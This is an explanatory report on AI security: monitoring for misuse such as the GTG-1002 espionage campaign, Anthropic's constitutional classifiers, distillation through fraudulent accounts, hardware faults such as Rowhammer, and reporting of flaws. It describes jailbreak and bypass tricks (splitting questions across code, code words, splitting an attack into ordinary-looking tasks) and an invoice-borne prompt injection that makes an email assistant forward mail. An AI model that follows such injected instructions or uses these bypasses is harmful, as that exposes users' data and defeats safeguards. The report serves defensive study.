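The group's origin is also disputed. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour similar to those of earlier Chinese operations, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. In Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, a Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected the attribution as "unfounded speculation", and at that time no independent agency had confirmed it.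 MITRE's catalogue describes the campaign's link to China as "likely". The attribution matters to governments, but Anthropic would have had to close the accounts whoever was behind them.

### Where a supplier can look for misuse

The fictional e-mail company has the same problem on a smaller scale with the fraudster who asks for payment reminders. A classifier that reads only one exchange can't distinguish him from the trainer who teaches staff to recognise fraud.

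The account's history is more informative. The trainer asks for three payment reminders in a week, while the fraudster asks for 400 in one night, each addressed to a different person. The company can limit how many an account may request, or have an employee review any account that suddenly requests hundreds.

If the fraudster spreads his requests over 100 accounts, each account produces only four reminders. The company then has to look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, a shared internet address or the same spelling mistake in every request. These links can be misleading, because everyone in a student residence may share an internet address.

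Finally, the company can use outside intelligence, such as a bank's list of account numbers that have appeared on fraudulent bills. If the assistant has put one of those numbers into a draft, the company can find the user account that requested the draft, even if the text looks harmless.

GTG-1002 tried to get past checks on single exchanges by splitting its attack into ordinary-looking jobs, but this also produced a very large number of requests. A supplier that looks at the whole account has a better chance of noticing the attack, because a person who tests a client's network rarely works on several other organisations at the same time. The supplier also needs some outside information, because the requests can't prove whether a network's owner has agreed to a test.

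### Classifiers that read every exchange

Checks on single exchanges work better when the answer itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Anthropic developed its constitutional classifiers for such cases. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote thousands of example conversations from this list. Software then translated and rephrased them and added known jailbreaks, and the researchers trained two classifiers on the results.

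One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The second classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the user can start reading before the answer is finished.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered.

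This prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The researchers then built a less strict version and ran automated tests on it, using kinds of attack they had left out of its training. It blocked 95 per cent of the attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

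The good result against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different versions. The 0.38-point increase in refusals is also a rough estimate, because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Anthropic later acknowledged that one universal jailbreak had turned up in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

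### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a forbidden question across many harmless-looking pieces of program code and tell the model to reassemble it. They could also use code words, so that an answer about dangerous chemicals seemed to be about food flavourings. A classifier given only the answer could not detect the hidden meaning.

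Such tricks also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly without them, 49 per cent with one trick and 32.3 per cent with another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive bad advice, though the difference between the two tricks suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy less.

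The new classifiers read the answer together with the question. To save computing power, the final system works in two stages. First, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already calculates while it writes, which takes almost no extra computation. If the sum is too high, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system combines both scores.

The researchers compared four designs:

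| Design | Extra computing, compared with the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found by attackers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Same, with a small classifier as first stage | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

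The saving in computing power is large. If the earlier design increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent, 3.5 per cent of that increase would be less than 1 per cent of what the model needs.

Refusals fell by less than the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise. The 0.38 per cent figure comes from the 2025 study. In their own comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073 per cent, and two of the other new designs refused less than the final one.

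It is also too early to conclude that the final system is the hardest to defeat. At the earlier design's rate, testers would find an average of between three and four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but about 12 per cent of the time they would find only one or none by luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with the small classifier, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

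All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they do not indicate how well a classifier would recognise a spy who asks for a network scan.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose customers have 10 million conversations with a model in a month and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. That is about 10,000 harmless conversations, so the share of flags that are right is:

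95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags point to real misuse. If employees spend five minutes on each flag, they need about 840 hours to find 95 harmful conversations.

Now the supplier adds a second, slower check that reads only the flagged conversations. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
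|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | about 86 | 100 | 46% |

Nearly half the remaining flags are correct, and the employees need only about 15 hours, but the supplier misses about 14 harmful conversations instead of 5.

The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to the word "poison", the second will also flag the crime novels that the first flagged by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and that pairing the probe with a classifier worked better than pairing the two classifiers.

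A supplier with a second check can also make the first one more sensitive. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent. Applied to 10 million conversations, those rates would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the conversations were harmful, at least 98 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes.

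Most users can tolerate a rare mistaken refusal because they can rephrase the question. The same error rate would be unacceptable if the supplier closed an account or called the police after every flag.

### Counting flags per account

The supplier can make the first classifier more useful by counting flags per account. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 200,000 accounts with 50 conversations each, and all the harmful conversations come from ten of those accounts, with ten harmful conversations each. The supplier investigates every account with at least three flags in a month.

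An innocent account has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of getting three false flags, so about four accounts out of 200,000 will get them. All ten harmful accounts will almost certainly reach three flags. The supplier therefore has to investigate about 14 accounts, ten of which are harmful.

This wrongly assumes that false flags hit accounts at random. A professional security tester or a toxicologist may trigger the classifier every day. The supplier should therefore ask such customers about their work before closing their accounts, and it can record their answers so that it doesn't question the same person every month.

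The method also fails if the attacker uses 100 accounts for one harmful conversation each. No account will then reach three flags, so the supplier has to search for links between accounts again.

### Copying a model with millions of questions

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude to improve their own models. They allegedly generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, far more accounts than the espionage campaign used.

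In this method, called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The weaker model learns to imitate some of the strong model's abilities, even though the developer never sees the strong model's weights. The competitor who copies the credit company's model would use the same method.

According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, which summarises Anthropic's post, more than 13 million of the exchanges came from MiniMax, more than 3.4 million from Moonshot and more than 150,000 from DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on valuable skills such as programming, using tools and reasoning step by step. The developers allegedly reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which forward requests and hide the original sender from the supplier.

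A classifier for dangerous content does not help here, because a question about programming is harmless whoever asks it. The number of questions per account may not stand out either, since sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few months. The suspicious pattern is thousands of supposedly separate customers covering the same narrow range of tasks in a similar way, perhaps with shared payment details or at coordinated times.

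Anthropic describes distillation as a common and legitimate way for AI companies to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that the accounts were fraudulent and that the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. A defender of the three companies could argue that they paid for the answers, and that AI developers have themselves trained on other people's text without asking. That argument doesn't justify false identities, but it makes it less obvious that training on the answers was wrong in itself.

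None of the three companies seems to have published a detailed reply, so the numbers and the attribution come only from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check them. If a new model answers like Claude, its developer may have distilled Claude or trained on web pages that contain Claude's answers.

A supplier can make its model harder to copy by verifying the identity of heavy users, limiting how fast new accounts can send requests and showing only a summary of the model's reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers. The supplier needs to act quickly because closing an account prevents further questions but doesn't recover the answers a competitor has already collected.

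### Models that nobody can watch

Anthropic has continued to publish cases of misuse since GTG-1002. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a German catalogue of malware research, links to an Anthropic report from September 2026 and lists 37 group labels for that report. The list doesn't show what share of misuse Anthropic detects, because it leaves out the groups Anthropic missed.

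Some attackers will avoid hosted models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group had good reason to build its own system, since Anthropic was likely to notice the group's activity. She suspected that the group wanted people to see what it could do. The operators may also have preferred the better model and expected to stay hidden for longer.

Anyone can run a downloadable model on a private computer, where the supplier cannot see the requests or answers and has no account to close. Users can leave out any classifiers that come with the model. This freedom also helps defenders, such as the investigators at Hugging Face, whose attack log the commercial models refused to analyse. But the supplier has to deal with misuse before release, by testing what the model can do and deciding whether to publish it.

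Suppliers of hosted models can make that decision for each group of customers. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (April 2026). OpenAI chose a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Checking customers before giving them access would have made GTG-1002's cover story harder to maintain, since a fictitious security firm has no genuine clients to name. Such checks also exclude small firms and independent researchers who can't easily prove who they are.

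### What monitoring costs users

To find misuse, a supplier has to examine the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. In the example with 10 million conversations, without a second automatic check, employees would read about 10,000 harmless ones to find 95 harmful ones. Some of the harmless ones would contain medical questions, business secrets or a lawyer's notes. The second check reduces the harmless conversations they read to 100, which protects privacy and saves work.

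Even measuring the false alarms requires access to real conversations. Sharma and colleagues had contractors supply the harmless training examples instead of using customers' conversations. But they still needed 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from real users to estimate how often the classifiers would refuse them.

The other kinds of monitoring require different data. Counting flags means keeping a record of each customer over time, and looking for links means comparing payment details and internet addresses. Sharing traces of an attack with other companies can also pass on information about an innocent customer whose account was stolen.

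The e-mail company can reduce this intrusion by keeping a flag and its date longer than the conversation, showing employees only the flagged passages, and recording who has read what. It should tell its buyers about the monitoring, because the e-mails belong to their customers and staff. The hardest decision is how soon to delete the conversations. Deleting them after a day would protect users well, but after an alarm like the one in September 2025, the company would have almost nothing left from the previous two weeks.

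## Disruption: a city blackout and faults in memory chips

A power cut or a faulty chip can stop an AI system or corrupt its results even if the supplier trained the model well and nobody has altered its input. Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers such faults. Monitoring customers helps a supplier against misuse but not against these faults.

### Robotaxis in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that some taxis stopped mid-ride. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

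Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes turns. If the software's confidence is low, the car can request a remote employee's confirmation before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sent so many requests at once that the employees fell behind, and the waiting cars worsened the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced these confirmations early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

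At a later hearing at San Francisco City Hall, Waymo said that about 70 employees at a time assist its cars worldwide (CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). With a fleet of more than 2,500, that is at least 35 cars per employee. This can be enough if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes an employee one minute and the fleet sends an average of 50 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 70 will arrive in the same minute less than 1% of the time. If a blackout raises the average to 100, the queue grows by 30 requests a minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 13 minutes to reach an employee.

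The waiting cars probably made matters worse, since a blocked junction is another unusual situation that may trigger more requests for help. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Employees may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Dozens of stopped cars can also hold up a fire engine, even though stopping is often the safest choice for a single car in doubt.

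At 4 p.m. during the blackout, Waymo's press office said the service was still running. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day. There were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, and Waymo apologised because city officials had struggled to reach it. A supplier could pause its service automatically once requests wait longer than, say, two minutes, so that it doesn't depend on officials getting through.

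CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. Waymo doesn't mention this in its account. If the network did fail, the blackout disabled both the traffic lights and the cars' backup for dark lights, which was help from Waymo employees. Adding employees to shorten the queue wouldn't help cars they can't reach. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, said the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one.

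### What Waymo changed

Waymo announced a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for fire crews and police. Reducing requests for human checks would be a better remedy than employing more staff who would have nothing to do on most days. But the update removes some human checks at junctions where the software has low confidence, and Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests before or after the update.

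Two outside experts called for further measures in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The engineer Philip Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted a backup for the remote staff.

The next mass failure came on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the streets for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). Information about power cuts wouldn't have prevented that. San Francisco's mayor then asked California for stricter rules for emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after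 S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews. A supplier can't foresee every cause of a mass failure, but it can simulate half its fleet needing help within ten minutes.

### How one bit can ruin a model

A memory chip failure can be harder to notice than the cars that stopped in the street, because the system may keep running and give wrong answers.

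Most AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. GPU memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row very often, charge can leak in the neighbouring rows and flip a bit there. Attacks that exploit this are called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The researchers searched four sections of its memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip.

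They then attacked five image classifiers. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker arranged for the victim's model to occupy a piece of memory with a vulnerable bit. Flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent, slightly below the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among its 1,000 categories. Flipping a bit in another position reduced ResNet50's accuracy only to 80.24 per cent.

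The position matters because of how a computer stores fractions. The models used 16 bits per weight: one for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for the digits *m*, called the mantissa:

value = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

A weight of 0.03125 has *e* = 10 and *m* = 0. In binary, this exponent is 01010.

| Bit that flips | Result | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the mantissa | *m* = 1 | 0.03128 |
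| Seventh-lowest bit of the mantissa | *m* = 64 | 0.0332 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | *e* = 26 (binary 11010) | 2,048 |

The highest bit of the exponent counts for 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Most weights in a neural network are between −1 and 1, and all weights in that range have a 0 in this position. The model adds up many products of weights and inputs. If 1,000 products have a size of about 0.03 and mixed signs, their sum is typically around 1. If one product is instead 2,048, it makes up almost all of the sum, which the model then uses in later calculations.

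The 0.08 per cent was the worst result of 50 attempts, each on a different weight. But an attacker needed only eight attempts on average to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99 per cent. The attack required a shared GPU with error correction switched off. It did little damage to models with 32 bits per weight, because none of the flips hit the critical bit.

A checksum of the model's file won't reveal this attack, because the file on the disk hasn't changed. The supplier has to check the copy in the GPU's memory, for instance by looking for weights far larger than any in the original. It can also send the model a few questions with known answers every minute. If the model answers wrongly, the supplier can reload it from the disk onto another GPU.

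### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. A small version protects four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with three check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

| Check | Data bits in the group |
|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *d* |
| 2 | *a*, *c*, *d* |
| 3 | *b*, *c*, *d* |

If *c* flips, checks 2 and 3 fail but check 1 still holds. Only *c* belongs to exactly those two groups, so the memory controller flips it back. If *b* and *c* both flip, the changes cancel out in check 3, but checks 1 and 2 fail, which wrongly points to *a*. ECC therefore adds one more check over all the bits. Two flips leave the total even while other checks fail, which shows an error the controller can't repair. Three flips make the total odd, just as one flip does, so the controller may "correct" the wrong bit and report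 no problem.

ECC would have corrected every flip the researchers found, but it is off by default on the A6000. It takes up 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed the AI programs in the 2025 study by 3 to 10 per cent. In July 2025 NVIDIA urged its customers to switch it on (The Hacker News, 2025).

A year later this was no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) accessed the critical rows more intensively and caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the 2025 attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16-byte block. On four types of workstation GPU with ECC turned off, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips.

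The A6000 was the only GPU on which the researchers could test the attack with ECC turned on. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets it. If recovery takes 18 minutes, as in an earlier study of cloud computers, the attack makes the machine unavailable 22.7 per cent of the time. The researchers also used multiple bit flips to take control of the computer containing the GPU.

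The researchers found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested that use other kinds of memory, including the stacked memory common in data centres, or on newer cards that use the same kind as the vulnerable cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack code will become public on 15 November 2026 and that a complete fix requires new hardware.

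NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance still recommends ECC, but together with other measures. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, summarises these as restricting the GPU's access to the computer's main memory, checking who shares each GPU and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack early. But Lin and colleagues found that their counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, so an alarm should react to the rise rather than the total.

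The e-mail company can avoid most of this risk by renting whole GPUs instead of sharing them with strangers. This costs more, and the company still has to be careful about which programs it runs on them.

### Wrong results without an attacker

Chips also malfunction on their own. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. These failures are expensive but obvious, because the training stops and the engineers have to restart it from the last checkpoint.

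In silent data corruption, a faulty chip calculates a wrong result and gives no error signal. ECC doesn't catch this kind of error, because the memory correctly stores the wrong number. Meta found such faults in about 1 in 1,000 of its machines. At that rate, a training run on 2,000 machines would include about two faulty ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks.

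*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy machines with faulty ones that a cloud company had removed from service. Most of the faulty machines' computing errors were small, but they could still lead a model to different final weights, and some caused sudden jumps in its training loss. Different weights aren't necessarily worse, but the supplier can't easily tell whether they are.

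The most reliable test is to run every calculation on two machines and compare the results, but this doubles the computing power needed. Models mostly multiply tables of weights by lists of inputs, which allows a check that needs less computing. If a table has 4,096 rows, the supplier adds one more row that contains the sum of each column. The last number in the result should then equal the sum of the other 4,096, apart from rounding. The extra row increases the number of multiplications by well under a tenth of a per cent.

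In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao instead look for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating a step helps if the fault was temporary, but a permanently faulty chip may produce the same error again, so the supplier also has to find and replace it. Meta did this kind of work when it began using AMD GPUs, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training failures more than halved from its peak as engineers resolved several kinds of fault, including silent corruption.

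### Inputs that take too long to process

An attacker can also make a system unavailable without touching its hardware, usually by flooding it with requests. Against a language model, a few requests may be enough, because some take far more computation than others. The model generates its output token by token, so longer output takes more computation, and many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A long input also adds work, because the model relates each token to the ones before it. Doubling the input's length roughly quadruples that part of the work.

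Suppose the e-mail company's server can generate 30,000 tokens a second and a normal request needs 300, so it can handle 100 normal requests a second. An attacker finds a puzzle that keeps the model reasoning for 30,000 tokens, so one such request per second occupies the whole server. If the company allows each account ten requests a minute, the attacker needs only six accounts to do this.

The company should therefore limit computation as well as requests. If each account had a budget of 20,000 tokens per minute, the attacker would need 90 accounts. A cap on each answer, such as 4,000 tokens, prevents a single request from running for long, though a customer with a 200-page contract may also hit it. The company can offer such customers a separate, slower queue so that long jobs don't delay short ones. An agent also needs a step limit, because it could otherwise repeat a failing action for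 hours.

The attacker doesn't need an account if he hides the puzzle in an e-mail that the assistant will read. The computation then counts against the victim's budget, and a strict limit may lock the victim out. The company can reduce this problem by giving each incoming e-mail its own small budget. It should also limit how many extra servers it rents automatically. Without that limit, the service may stay available, but the company receives a very large bill.

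### Spare copies that fail together

A supplier can prepare for many kinds of failure by running a second copy of its system. If each copy is available 99.5 per cent of the time and the two fail independently, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or 0.0025 per cent. But some failures hit both. If *u* is the share of time that one copy is down and *β* the share of its failures that also affect the other, both are down for about:

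*βu* + ((1 − *β*)*u*)²

| Arrangement | Available | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two independent copies | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Two copies, a tenth of failures hit both | about 99.95% | about 4.6 hours |

In the last case, a third copy would save only about ten minutes a year if the shared failures hit all three. The supplier would do better to find out what the copies have in common. They may be in the same building, receive the same software update at the same time or check passwords with the same login service.

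Many suppliers rent their servers from the same few cloud companies. If the e-mail company keeps both copies in one cloud, a failure of that cloud's network can stop both. A buyer that pays a second supplier as a backup faces the same risk if both suppliers use that cloud.

Running the same model on two clouds doesn't help if the fault is in the model. An instruction planted in an e-mail that works on one copy will probably work on the other, and both copies refuse the same requests. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack log at Hugging Face, the investigators needed a different model. A supplier that keeps a second model ready has to test its prompts and filters with both, because wording that works well with one may work badly with the other.

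The spare copy also needs enough capacity. If two servers share the work, each running at 70 per cent of capacity, and one fails, the other is left with 140 per cent of the work it can handle. It may then fail too, for much the same reason that Waymo's remote staff fell behind.

### Planning to work without the model

A fallback plan sets out what each function does when the model is unavailable. The e-mail company can let summaries wait, and its users can write their own replies for a day. The spam filter is more urgent, so a smaller model on another server could take over. If that fails too, the company has to choose between delivering unchecked messages and holding them back. It might deliver most but hold those with links to payment pages.

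Under the credit company's plan, the lenders' employees will assess applications by hand. They can do this for ten applications a day but not for 500, so the lenders have to decide in advance which applicants can wait. The lenders also need people who still know how to assess an application without a score.

Both companies should test their plans by switching off the main model on an ordinary morning, with staff ready to switch it back on. They should also practise the restart, because thousands of delayed requests may arrive at once and overload the system again. Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to the depots in waves.

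## Reports from outside: how 264 AI suppliers receive them

Outsiders often notice a flaw before the supplier does. Researchers from another company found EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, and a user whose computer crashed exposed the malicious LiteLLM packages. The supplier can repair such a flaw only if the finder knows where to report it and someone reads the report.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, examined how AI suppliers handle reports from outside. The researchers took product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research company, and merged them into one list of 264 suppliers without duplicates. They then looked for each supplier's reporting policy on its website, on the platforms that run reporting programmes and through search engines.

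The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the 264 suppliers, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent had a policy for accepting reports but didn't pay for them, and 8 per cent gave little more than a contact address. Only 8 per cent of model developers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but those would probably also be hard for someone reporting a flaw to find.

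### Which flaws the policies accept

Only 48 suppliers, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how many accepted or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through queries) | 9 | 1 |
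| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Suppliers nearly always accept a flaw if the policy describes it by the damage to the system, such as access to another customer's data. They are less consistent when the policy names a technique, and they often exclude flaws that consist only of bad text. The numbers are small, so if one more supplier accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the share accepting them would rise from 27 to 36 per cent. Some percentages for harmful output and hallucination in the study's text don't match these counts.

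The oldest AI-related change the researchers found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Asana reportedly accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020. That is surprisingly early, since most discussion of prompt injection began after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The study also gives two different months for Asana's change, March and June. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in 2025 up to August. More than half of all the changes concerned what is in or out of scope.

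A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The policy for the programming tool Cursor had no AI rules, but its supplier repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's computer. The study also examined policies rather than cases, so it can't show how well suppliers handle the reports they receive.

### The path of a report

A researcher might discover that a sentence hidden in an invoice makes an AI e-mail assistant forward messages to a stranger. In coordinated disclosure, she tells the supplier first and keeps the flaw secret until the supplier has repaired it or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. AI complicates all five steps her report goes through: submission, reproduction, severity rating, repair and publication.

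A researcher who submits a report has to say exactly which system she tested. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and where she was, because one model may run in many products. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free text field.

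Next, an employee tries to reproduce the flaw. An ordinary software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, but a language model can respond differently to the same input. If the injection works in 30 per cent of attempts, an employee who tries it five times has a 17 per cent chance of never seeing it work and may reject a correct report. The researcher should therefore state how many times she tried it and how often it worked.

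To qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, an injection that hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This rule saves work, but applying it fairly takes many attempts. An injection that works 40 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts, but only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. The threshold also excludes some dangerous flaws. An attacker who sends an injection with a 10 per cent success rate to 50 employees will succeed with five of them on average.

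The severity of the flaw depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If a buyer requires employees to approve every outgoing message, the invoice does little harm, but a buyer with automatic forwarding could lose its whole mailbox. The e-mail company should rate the flaw for the most exposed setting it sells and tell buyers which settings reduce the danger.

The company might repair the flaw by retraining the model until it ignores the sentence. But the flaw may return when the company trains a new version on different data three months later. The company should therefore test every new version with the invoice and with several dozen rewordings of the sentence, since the model may have learned to ignore only the original wording.

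Publishing a flaw is difficult when other suppliers share it. The e-mail company built its assistant on a downloaded model, so the invoice may also work against every other product built on that model, and perhaps against unrelated models. If ten affected suppliers work independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its repair within 90 days, the chance that all ten finish in time is about 35 per cent. Publishing after 90 days exposes the customers of any supplier that hasn't finished, but waiting longer leaves everyone else uninformed.

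Piao and colleagues recommend that companies which build on someone else's model forward relevant reports to its developer or tell researchers which model they use. The e-mail company should do both, because it can fix its own software but may not be able to fix the model.

### Is a jailbreak a security flaw?

Suppliers disagree most about jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two practical reasons for excluding them. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who wrote it, which makes the harm to others hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Other suppliers state in their policies that such problems can't be reproduced consistently or repaired directly.

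These are good reasons not to pay for reports of every rude answer. They are weaker when an answer helps someone build a weapon, because the victims are then people outside the session. A supplier that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty still needs to hear about such answers. Eight suppliers in the Edinburgh study, including OpenAI and GitHub, offered a separate, unrewarded channel for reporting AI problems.

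Excluding bad output altogether would leave out much of the harm that the public sees. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the 320 incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to suppliers in their sample, but only 5 per cent of suppliers accepted reports about such problems. The 41 per cent figure may be too high, because the database relies heavily on news reports and journalists rarely hear about technical flaws that suppliers fix quietly.

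### A number in the CVE catalogue

When a supplier accepts a report about ordinary software, it often reserves a number in the public CVE catalogue and publishes the entry later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the days between reservation and publication as the minimum time a flaw stayed secret after its discovery. If the e-mail company reserves a number on 3 March and publishes the entry on 2 June, it has known about the flaw for at least 91 days.

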